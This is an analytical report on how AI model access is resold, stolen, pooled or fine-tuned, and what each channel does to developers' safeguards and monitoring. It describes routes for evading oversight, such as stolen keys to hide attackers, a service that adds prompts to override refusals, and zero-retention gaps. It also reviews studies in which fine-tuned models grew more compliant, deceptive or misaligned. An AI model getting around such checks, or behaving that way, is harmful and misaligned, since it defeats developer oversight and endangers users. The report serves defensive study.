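Most of the published figures on resold and stolen access come from Google. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that state-backed groups and ordinary criminals had moved from experimenting with AI models to using them on an industrial scale. According to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, Google reported in September that the average price of an AI account on the underground forums it watches had more than doubled during 2026, and that the numbers of buyers and sellers had both risen sharply. Demand was greatest for accounts with AI coding tools and commercial models such as Claude and Gemini.

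If prices rise while more sellers enter a market, demand has probably grown faster than supply. But legitimate access also became more expensive over the same period, which would let thieves charge more even if demand stayed the same. Prices also don't indicate how many people buy accounts or what they do with them.

Google's report of November 2026 is about stolen access, which the security press calls LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes the report's largest case, in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in costs. The high cost per call, a little under $2, suggests long jobs, such as coding, rather than short questions.

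The attacker was supplying a resale service that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google's researchers think the service can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they also see some groups breaking into companies and others reselling the access. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day. In several incidents, the victim's AI services were switched off before the break-in, so there was no normal pattern of use to compare with the thief's.

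Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes three victims. One organisation lost nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation lost $600,000 in credits, and a software architect received a bill for $25,000. The first may also be one of the victims Google reported, so adding the losses together could count it twice.

To estimate how many accounts are at risk, Okta searched one batch of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers. It found 561 Anthropic login tokens on 404 of them (about 7%), and 164 of those tokens were still valid when the data appeared online. It also found 24 working API keys for four AI services. Okta concludes that most of the computers held AI-related tokens, but that seems to depend on counting Google's. A Google token can give access to a person's email and documents as well as Gemini, so finding one doesn't show that the person used AI.

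The resale services that Okta examined were fairly small. Okta found more than half a dozen advertisements, with discounts of 70% to 90%. Configuration mistakes revealed that one service had 881 users and another had nearly 970, according to The Hacker News. Both claimed to keep prices low by using the free credits that cloud and AI companies give to new customers or start-ups. The Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger, but Okta gives no user numbers for them.

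Okta's evidence on fraudulent sign-ups is harder to interpret. The company recorded more than 105,000 attempts to register with one AI video company from only 251 internet addresses. The August study gives the period as June 2023 to July 2026, whereas Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, gives it as one month of 2026. If Kirk is right, the monthly rate is 37 times as high as the August study implies.

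All these figures count money, calls, accounts or users. Half a million calls cost the victim the same amount whether the buyer uses them to write ordinary software or to attack hospitals, so the size of the bill doesn't show how much harm was done with the answers.

### Price and location

Most buyers of discounted access probably just want to pay less. Cost also matters to criminals, and ITmedia reports that price is the main obstacle for attackers who want to use capable models.

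Anthropic describes two criminal operations that ran on their victims' keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group, which had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, broke into an AI company's testing system and switched its own work to the keys it found there. Stolen keys gave these groups free computing, something to sell, and a way to make their activity look like the owner's. The second group also wanted a more capable model and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

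Other buyers can't get access legally at any price. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan, and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. The American developers forbid use of these models in China, so a programmer there may use a reseller for work that would be acceptable elsewhere.

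A reseller's customers can also do more troubling work. Anthropic found one reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one of them used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The laboratory involved was associated with a state and claimed to have high-containment facilities. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen it.

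A scientist in a permitted country could presumably have got the same answer from an ordinary account. The reseller therefore removed the location restriction, along with any chance for Anthropic to consider which laboratory was asking. For research with both medical and military uses, losing that chance may matter more than a somewhat weaker refusal would. Anthropic likewise concludes that in such work a developer needs to know something about the user and the institution. It doesn't claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm.

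Many people disguise their location without a reseller. The staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions used virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from, and foreign phone numbers to open their own Claude accounts. A freelance team in Russia building software for armed drones rented servers abroad. These people got around the location limit but still had accounts of their own, which Anthropic could study and ban.

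### Anonymity

Stolen keys hide an attacker better. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. He ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, so his requests mixed with those of the keys' owners. He got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations and other targets that Anthropic tracked.

As Kirk notes, investigators have more trouble tracing an attack to its source when the attacker used stolen AI access, because the access leads them first to its owner, who is also a victim.

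Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that two groups linked to China sought disposable or pooled accounts. One tried software that registers paid accounts and immediately cancels them, which helps protect the group's work from bans. The other, which has attacked governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. Pooling also shares costs, so anonymity may not have been the only reason for it.

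Techzine reports that another China-linked group avoids commercial developers by running open-weight models on computers it has broken into, where no developer can monitor the requests. The group therefore goes without the most capable closed models.

### Copying a model

Resellers also supply AI companies that want to copy a competitor's model. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of secretly doing it to Claude. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account.

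Some resellers charge customers for access and also sell records of their conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversation records that intermediaries had saved, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a resale service, probably to collect such records. The value of these records may help explain how some resellers can charge so little. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and made the attributions itself, although it expresses high confidence in them.

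Distillation may also produce a model that has Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The company that made the copy decides what protections to add, and protecting Claude's accounts better afterwards can't add safeguards to the copy.

### Weaker safeguards

SC Media summarises August 2026 findings from ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, about a service that openly markets itself as an unrestricted AI for criminals. The service has no model of its own. It rents Claude, Grok, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 and adds instructions meant to override their refusals. It buys each part from a different legitimate supplier, so no supplier sees the whole operation.

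A customer who prefers this service to Claude's own app because it promises fewer refusals has the same motive as in weakest-channel arbitrage. It is less clear whether the service keeps its promise, since SC Media gives no success rate and the service has an obvious reason to exaggerate. The service could also send the hardest requests to whichever model refuses least, so an answer from it wouldn't show that Claude's safeguards had failed.

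In an earlier case, a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service, getting round its safeguards, and selling the access to people who wanted harmful images. If the allegations are right, the buyers wanted content that the service was supposed to block, and the group had to defeat the filters itself because the stolen keys alone didn't remove them.

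According to Anthropic, Zhipu, one of the companies accused of distillation, tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, the version of Claude with strong safeguards. It gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. This is a documented case of users seeking weaker safeguards, but they did so by switching to different models, with different capabilities.

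The platform for life scientists is closer to an example of choosing between channels for the same model. It accessed Claude partly through services with zero data retention, where the provider doesn't keep customers' requests, to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic doesn't name the services. This kind of access can leave a developer with little to examine later, even if a classifier checks every request as it arrives.

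When Claude refused a request, however, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead of trying another route to Claude. The platform's developers had access to Claude through zero-retention services, resellers and fake accounts, and later through consumer subscriptions, and they knew that their customers disliked being blocked. If one of these routes had been much more permissive about dangerous biology, they would have had a strong reason to use it. Perhaps the classifiers were about equally strict on all of them, or switching to a competitor was easier.

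A researcher working on bird flu also used weaker models. This person disguised their location to reach Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and exchanged thousands of messages about experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. All the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic believes that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these weaker ones, and that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. But it doesn't describe any failed attempts on the stronger models, so the researcher may have had other reasons, such as price.

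### How many cases are arbitrage?

The table sorts 21 cases from 2026 in which people used or supplied resold, stolen or pooled access. Many cases involved more than one motive, and the table lists each under the motive with the best evidence. It leaves out cases in which people only disguised the location of their own accounts.

| Main motive | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Two discount services (Okta); a service supplied with stolen keys (Help Net Security); a seller of fake Claude access and two criminal groups using victims' keys (Anthropic) | 6 |
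| Location | Resellers in Beijing (Feldman); the platform for life scientists, the reseller behind the poxvirus application and the dating-app studio (Anthropic) | 4 |
| Anonymity | Two China-linked groups (Google Threat Intelligence Group); the French-speaking activist (Anthropic) | 3 |
| Copying a model's abilities | Seven Chinese AI companies (Anthropic) | 7 |
| Weaker safeguards | The "unrestricted" service (SC Media) | 1 |

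Only the last case is clearly about getting the same models to refuse less. But account monitoring is also a safeguard, and someone who uses a stolen key to avoid a ban is choosing the channel that hinders them least. On that broader view, five cases count, including the three anonymity cases and the platform for life scientists. In the other 16, people got access that was cheap or forbidden to them, or copied a model. Zhipu is among these 16 because the weaker safeguards it found were on other models.

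These numbers don't measure how common each motive is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse. The seven copying cases overlap, since some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Someone who is refused by an app and then gets the answer through an API would probably not appear in any of these reports, because that wouldn't look like an organised operation.

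Mythos, the version of Claude that Anthropic offers to vetted organisations, would be the obvious target for anyone seeking a strong model with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic found no misuse of Mythos from December 2025 to August 2026, and no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its preview version. Either the checks on applicants worked, or few people tried to get past them, or Anthropic failed to notice those who did.

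### What happened after a ban

Several users regained access soon after Anthropic banned them. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform for life scientists and worked with partners to take down its network. The operator had access again within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through services with zero data retention. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the company moved its traffic to a second pool. The reseller behind the poxvirus application shared some of its connections with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

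When one account in a large pool is banned, the operator loses little more than the price of a replacement. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all the accounts at once. It can also demand proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of users who don't provide that proof.

A user may also use more than one company's models. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse, and the tip led Anthropic to an account used to mass-produce political posts in Kenya. Anthropic doesn't report whether the person moved to Claude because OpenAI took action or had already been using both.

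These examples make bans look weaker than they may be. A developer notices banned users who return and get caught again, but not those who give up or those who return undetected under a new name. To measure the effect of bans, a developer would need to follow everyone it banned during some period and estimate how many returned, including those it failed to recognise.

It would also need to report which channel each of them used, and Anthropic often doesn't. Anthropic describes in detail how a Russian espionage group and a group of operators in China, at least two of them students, used Claude, but not whether they went through their own accounts, a cloud platform or a reseller. For its two cases about toxins and venoms, it says only that the users were in unsupported regions. Without knowing the channel, readers can't tell whether misuse is concentrated on the channels with the least protection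 or simply on those with the most users.

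## Who runs the safeguards on cloud platforms and in partner products?

A model's developer may not hold the records that would reveal misuse. Anthropic offers Claude Fable through its own API and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By default, it requires 30 days' storage and automated review on all of them, but which company handles the storage and review depends on the cloud. A partner product puts one more company between the developer and the user, and thousands of its users may look to the developer like a single customer.

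### One model on four platforms

The table shows who did what for Fable in late 2026, according to the companies' guidance to customers.

| Task | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening requests live | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifiers, operator undisclosed; AWS checks images for child abuse | Anthropic's filters; Google checks images for child abuse | Anthropic |
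| Storing requests and answers | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Reading flagged content | Anthropic | AWS | Google; Anthropic's part undisclosed | Anthropic |
| Suspending a customer | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Anthropic; Microsoft's part undisclosed |

The guidance doesn't give the number of customers flagged or suspended, or the level of suspicion that leads to either.

On its own API, Anthropic normally deletes stored requests after 30 days. It can keep requests for up to two years if its classifiers flag them, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

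On Bedrock, AWS keeps the records and doesn't pass them to Anthropic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and checks it automatically, and its staff may read whatever a classifier flags. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers who don't permit this review can't use Fable on Bedrock. AWS can also ask customers about suspicious use and suspend those who don't answer.

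This arrangement is new. In early June 2026, according to an older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the checks were automatic and no human read customers' requests. When Fable launched a few days later, AWS required customers to agree to data sharing before using it. By October, AWS had replaced that requirement with review by its own staff.

Anthropic still has some power over Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reports that on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable and Mythos from all users, citing a US export-control directive. It is less clear how Anthropic would single out one Bedrock customer. Anthropic says its classifiers and enforcement systems cover all traffic to these models, but in April 2026 AWS told customers that model developers have no access to the Bedrock accounts where their models run. Both statements can be true if AWS runs classifiers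 that Anthropic supplies, but neither company has explained what Anthropic would then learn when a classifier blocks a request.

Unlike AWS, Google requires customers to let it share their Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, under the rules in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google and Anthropic both run automated checks on the logs. Google's employees may read flagged requests, and Google can suspend a customer from its AI platform or from its whole cloud. Google's own live filter for Claude looks only for child abuse material in the images that users submit, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. For everything else, live screening depends on the filters that Anthropic supplies with the model.

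Anthropic runs Claude itself on Microsoft's platform, Foundry. Some Claude models run on Microsoft's computers, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic still operates the service and reviews flagged content. For OpenAI's models on the same platform, Microsoft runs the filters and reviews suspected abuse, and OpenAI sees neither the requests nor the answers. A business that uses both companies' models through one Microsoft account therefore has two companies monitoring it for misuse.

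Customers can find this confusing. Meyer (*Clarification Need*, April 2026) had already consulted Microsoft's documentation when he asked on its public forum what Anthropic keeps when people use Claude on Foundry, and whose terms decide it.

### What customers can have reduced

On all four platforms, some customers can get zero data retention, which switches off the storage. For Fable, Anthropic decides who qualifies, even on Bedrock. Anthropic offers the option temporarily, mainly for a business's own internal applications, and can withdraw it after misuse. The live classifiers still run for customers who have zero data retention.

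Microsoft allows larger reductions in safeguards for the models it sells directly, which include OpenAI's but not Claude. Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filters act. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn filters partly or fully off or to change the abuse monitoring, and only those managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme can get it. Changing the monitoring ends storage and human review, but automated review may continue. Microsoft can slow or suspend an account if it finds serious or repeated abuse.

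An approval on one channel doesn't necessarily carry over to another. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, OpenAI reviews requests for zero data retention on Google's cloud project by project, and its approvals for its own API don't count there. This is inconvenient for honest customers, but it means one mistaken approval doesn't remove the records everywhere.

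The 30-day rule covers only the models on Anthropic's list, all versions of Fable or Mythos. AWS stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings. Opus 5.5 isn't on the list either, although with its safeguards off it found nearly as many known software vulnerabilities as Mythos 5.2 did. Opus 5.5 has its own safeguards, but a patient attacker might prefer a slightly weaker model whose developer keeps fewer records.

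### What a developer misses when it keeps nothing

A classifier can still block an obviously harmful request under zero data retention. The difficulty is misuse that no single request reveals.

Suppose that one customer in 10,000 is preparing a cyberattack, and that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary programmer to send each of one customer's requests. After one request, the odds that the customer is an attacker are 1.5 to 10,000, so blocking the request would be absurd. If the requests are independent evidence, their ratios multiply. After 30 requests, the combined ratio is 1.5<sup>30</sup>, or about 190,000, and the odds are about 19 to 1 that the customer is an attacker. Real requests provide overlapping evidence, so a developer would need more than 30 to reach the same odds.

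For this calculation, the developer could delete each request and keep only a score. For Claude models that run on Microsoft's computers, Anthropic stores classifier scores and identifiers separately from customers' text. But two requests can each be ordinary and describe ransomware only when someone reads them together, and separate scores don't capture that. Investigators who discover a new kind of attack today also need the stored text to search last month's requests for earlier examples.

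Privacy terms can have a similar effect even when they don't use that name. For most of its own Gemini models, Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts customers with a master agreement, usually larger organisations. It does keep logs for a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive", but it keeps them inside the customer's own environment, and its staff have no right to read the logs of customers with master agreements.

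Developers are now trying to find patterns across requests without reading the text. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system automatically compares related requests, which stay either on the customer's computers or on OpenAI's, where they are encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem and can act on that, but it doesn't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal.

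Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic worked out with its business customers, alerts go to the customer, and Anthropic doesn't specify how much it learns from them. Alerting the customer works well when a thief is using a bank's stolen key, because the bank is the victim and will want to know. OpenAI's design deals better with a dishonest customer, such as a front for a reseller, because OpenAI also gets a signal. However, OpenAI may have to decide whether to cut off a business based on just a category and a severity rating.

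Neither system was ready when its developer announced it. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with no stored records, an option that lasts until the end of 2026 on Bedrock. Anthropic argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic reduces the risk by choosing which customers get this access, but that doesn't help much if someone steals a customer's key.

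### Partner products

People who use a partner product don't get the kind of login, age checks or crisis messages found in the developer's own app unless the partner builds them. Cloud platforms expect partners to do this work. AWS holds its customers responsible for what their users submit, and Google Cloud advises customers to turn on 30-day logging to track misuse by their users. Strauss and colleagues noted in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, covered users of the company's own app but not people who reached Claude through other businesses.

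Suppose four people start a companionship app. They use Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock and write a system prompt that has the model play a devoted partner who never breaks character. The app soon has 5,000 users, including a lonely 15-year-old boy.

The company can ask his age when he signs up, and an app store might check it, but AWS and Anthropic don't know that he exists.

In the first week he complains about his homework. The model could infer that he is young and answer more carefully, but the system prompt steers it towards romance. If the company's staff read conversations, one of them could notice his age. No one at AWS would, because AWS stores no data from this model.

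Suppose a user tells a company's chatbot that he wants to die. The model's training may lead it to respond with care, though chatbots gave direct answers to the most dangerous questions about suicide more often through APIs than in their own apps. The company could use a classifier to detect the message, show him a crisis line and alert a trained person. If it hasn't built any of these safeguards, he depends on the model's reply.

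Over the next two months he talks to the app for longer each day and mentions his friends less. No single message is alarming. The company has his whole history and his login times, so it is the only one of the three businesses that could see the change. His parents or a teacher might notice first.

Finally, his mother sends a complaint to the app's support address, because she can't find out from the app whose model it uses. If AWS's automatic checks have also found a problem, AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account, which belongs to the same four people.

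Even if AWS or Anthropic counted alarming messages, the boy's would be hard to spot. If each user sends 40 messages a day, the app sends 200,000. If ten users are in crisis and each sends two alarming messages that day, those 20 messages are 0.01% of the account's traffic. In a consumer app with separate accounts, the two messages would be 5% of what each of those users sent. Unless the company attaches an identifier for each user, the model developer's main remedy is to cut off the whole app, including users who have come to depend on it.

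### The person who searches and the person who stumbles

Unlike the boy, someone who wants help with fraud might look for an app with weak safeguards. Fraudsters already run requests through other companies' AI apps and badly built support chatbots, according to Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers*. They do it mainly to get free computing, but someone whose request was refused elsewhere could do the same.

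These two harms call for different priorities. A determined misuser tries several products and settles on the one with the weakest safeguards, so the risk of misuse depends mostly on that product. Vulnerable people usually stay with whichever product they happened to find, so the risk to them depends on the average strength of safeguards across products, weighted by the number of users.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of people use products that give a harmful answer 2% of the time, and 1% use a product that gives one 40% of the time. The average rate across users is about 2.4%. Halving the rate in the popular products lowers the average to about 1.4%, which protects many vulnerable people, but someone seeking harmful answers can still use the product that gives them 40% of the time. Fixing that product takes away this option but lowers the average only to 2%. A developer should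 therefore start with its most popular partners if it is worried about accidents, and look for the partners with the weakest safeguards if it is worried about deliberate misuse.

The two groups overlap, though. A person in despair who gets a hotline number from one chatbot may look for another that will keep talking.

### Can partners protect people better than the developer?

In some products, the company that builds on a model can run safeguards that the model's developer can't, because it knows more about its users and what the product is for. A bank can tell whether an employee asking about security flaws works on its security team. A company that sells an invoice sorter can block every request that isn't about invoices, which the developer of a general model couldn't do.

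Microsoft's healthcare agent service, a tool for building medical chatbots, logs problematic prompts by default and blocks an individual user who sends several in a short period, according to Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring*. Blocking one patient is more precise than suspending a whole hospital's account, and staff can review the log and unblock that person. Customers who connect one of OpenAI's models through Azure must also switch on filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and attempts to get round the safeguards.

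Microsoft built these controls, but a four-person start-up may lack both the money and the experience to do the same. A description of controls also doesn't show how well they work. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of large AI companies' own safety and reliability papers up to early 2025 dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, medicine and finance.

Partners also have different incentives. A bank loses money and may break the law if an employee misuses its AI system, so it has good reason to look for misuse. A companionship app may earn more the longer a troubled user keeps talking, so the company behind it has less reason to act on the harm, even though it can see that harm most clearly.

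## What happens to safeguards when customers can fine-tune the model?

Unlike customers on other channels, customers of a fine-tuning service change the model itself, which may remove the refusals it learned in training. Runtime safeguards can still work, because the company that hosts the altered model can screen requests and answers as before.

In the most common kind of fine-tuning, the customer uploads sample requests together with the answers it wants. The service then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more likely. If θ stands for the original parameters, and *x*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>i</sub> for each request and its answer, the service looks for the change Δ that minimises

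−Σ log *p*(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>; θ + Δ),

where *p* is the probability that the altered model gives the wanted answer. A customer that uploads 5,000 solved tax questions should get a model that is better at tax questions. But nothing in the formula rewards the model for refusing to write malware, so that tendency lasts only as far as Δ happens to leave it alone.

### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

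In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained both on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

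| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures for one model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker areas after training. Adding 250 to 1,000 refusal examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20%, still nearly four times the original. A customer who tries to remove a model's refusals can do so much more thoroughly than happened in these accidental cases.

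According to *DataShield* (2026), a model trained on harmless data still recognises harmful requests but becomes more likely to comply with requests of all kinds. This makes sense because nearly every example in an ordinary training set shows a model doing what someone asked.

The models that Qi and colleagues tested are long out of date, but fine-tuning can still weaken safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary training on maths problems, medical questions or general instructions weakened refusals in small open-weight models. A training method designed to protect refusals preserved more of them but slightly reduced performance on the task. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that, among medical models, UltraMedical became safer while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Some loss of safety is common,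 but a careful developer can apparently avoid it.

How much safety a model loses is hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also found that harmless training lowers safety, but its measurements varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the set-up. A business therefore can't determine its own risk from the table above. Results from small open-weight models also don't show how much safety a much larger hosted model would lose.

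### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers on unrelated subjects and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people, an effect they named emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

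The models in the earlier experiments gave harmful answers to people who asked for them, but emergent misalignment can affect someone who asks an innocent question. It therefore puts the ordinary users of any product that contains the altered model at risk. It is of little use to a person looking for the weakest channel, because that person wants a model that follows instructions.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised deception by 23 percentage points. Among 12 open-weight models, however, only two showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters.

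The misbehaviour also tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. The researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4o partway through training, but training it more gently removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the same effect from wrong advice as from bad code, after training GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. A company could train a model on wrong advice by accident, for instance by using old customer-service answers that nobody had checked, though these would also include plenty of good answers.

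Mixing harmless data into the training set may only hide the misalignment that harmful data causes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the context of the questions resembled the coding examples, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%, even though insecure code made up only 20% of the data. Training the models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the effect either.

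*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) confirms the basic finding in both of these OpenAI models and in two large Qwen models, which the researchers trained through a service called Tinker. So hosted fine-tuning could still produce the effect in models OpenAI released in 2025. The experiments don't cover GPT-5 or GPT-6.

### What the services check

Microsoft's cloud checks both the training data and the finished model, according to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. It screens the uploaded examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and withholds it from the customer if too many of its answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds, and any changes they have made to their live filters don't affect these checks.

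OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test in 13 categories, including illicit advice, instructions for self-harm and sexual content about minors. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. In 2023, Qi and colleagues proposed testing models after fine-tuning, and practice has since moved in that direction.

Screening the data can't prevent the accidents described above. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples that weaken safety can escape detection entirely. A filter won't flag 5,000 tax questions, and a filter for hate and violence won't flag bad advice about brakes.

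Testing the finished model is better because it can reveal a change in behaviour whatever the cause, but only in the categories the tests cover. Microsoft's four categories don't include malware or fraud, which were among the weaker areas in the 2023 experiments. OpenAI's 13 don't include deception, where Schreiber and Goldstein found their largest effect in GPT-4o. The researchers who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code were able to question the resulting models, so those models either passed OpenAI's tests or weren't subject to them.

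*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes a more flexible check, in which an AI agent examines the training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and estimates the risk. The agent could ask questions that resemble the training data, which might reveal hidden misbehaviour that standard questions miss.

Google's protections are less clear. The December 2025 version of a Google Cloud guide to fine-tuning Gemini mentioned neither safety screening of the data nor a safety test of the resulting model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* offers an optional evaluation after training. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, reports that Google has safety mitigations but gives no details.

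Classifiers, such as the live filters that Microsoft runs on its cloud, can catch some of what these checks miss. Suppose that a classifier misses one harmful answer in ten, whether or not the model has been fine-tuned. With the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, harmful answers would reach the user for 0.55% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 3.2% afterwards, a nearly sixfold increase. To make up for the lost refusals, the classifier would have to miss fewer than one in 50 harmful answers.

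The risk is greater if the customer can also turn off the classifiers, as Microsoft allows some customers to do. The customer would then have a model with weakened refusals and no filter. A host could avoid this by letting each customer loosen only one of the two protections.

### Which models can customers fine-tune?

The companies also limit who may fine-tune which model. The table covers closed models, whose developers don't publish the parameters, and gives dates where the information is older than autumn 2026.

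| Service | Models | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Existing users of fine-tuned models only; no new training from January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini; GPT-5 (May 2026) | GPT-5 in a private preview only |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite (December 2025) | Newer models appear to need special permission |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku (November 2025) | Anthropic's only model open to fine-tuning at that date |

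None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is GPT-5, which Microsoft listed for a private preview and OpenAI plans to withdraw from its own API in December.

Google used to give customers more access to fine-tuning. In November 2025, they could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Future of Life Institute treated as Google's leading model. In a forum post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer says that Google planned to shut that model down on October 17, 2026, and asks whether any successor will be open to fine-tuning. In *Allowlist request*, another customer, who found that only the 2.5 models could be tuned, asks for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

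Google still offers customers fine-tuning, however. In September, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models, in which the customer supplies a way of scoring answers instead of examples for the model to copy. The announcement doesn't specify which models.

### Does withholding fine-tuning close the route?

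OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and it will shut down GPT-4.1 and all the versions customers have trained on January 14, 2027. The reason seems to be commercial. Tessl, a software company, reports the decision under the heading that frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning.

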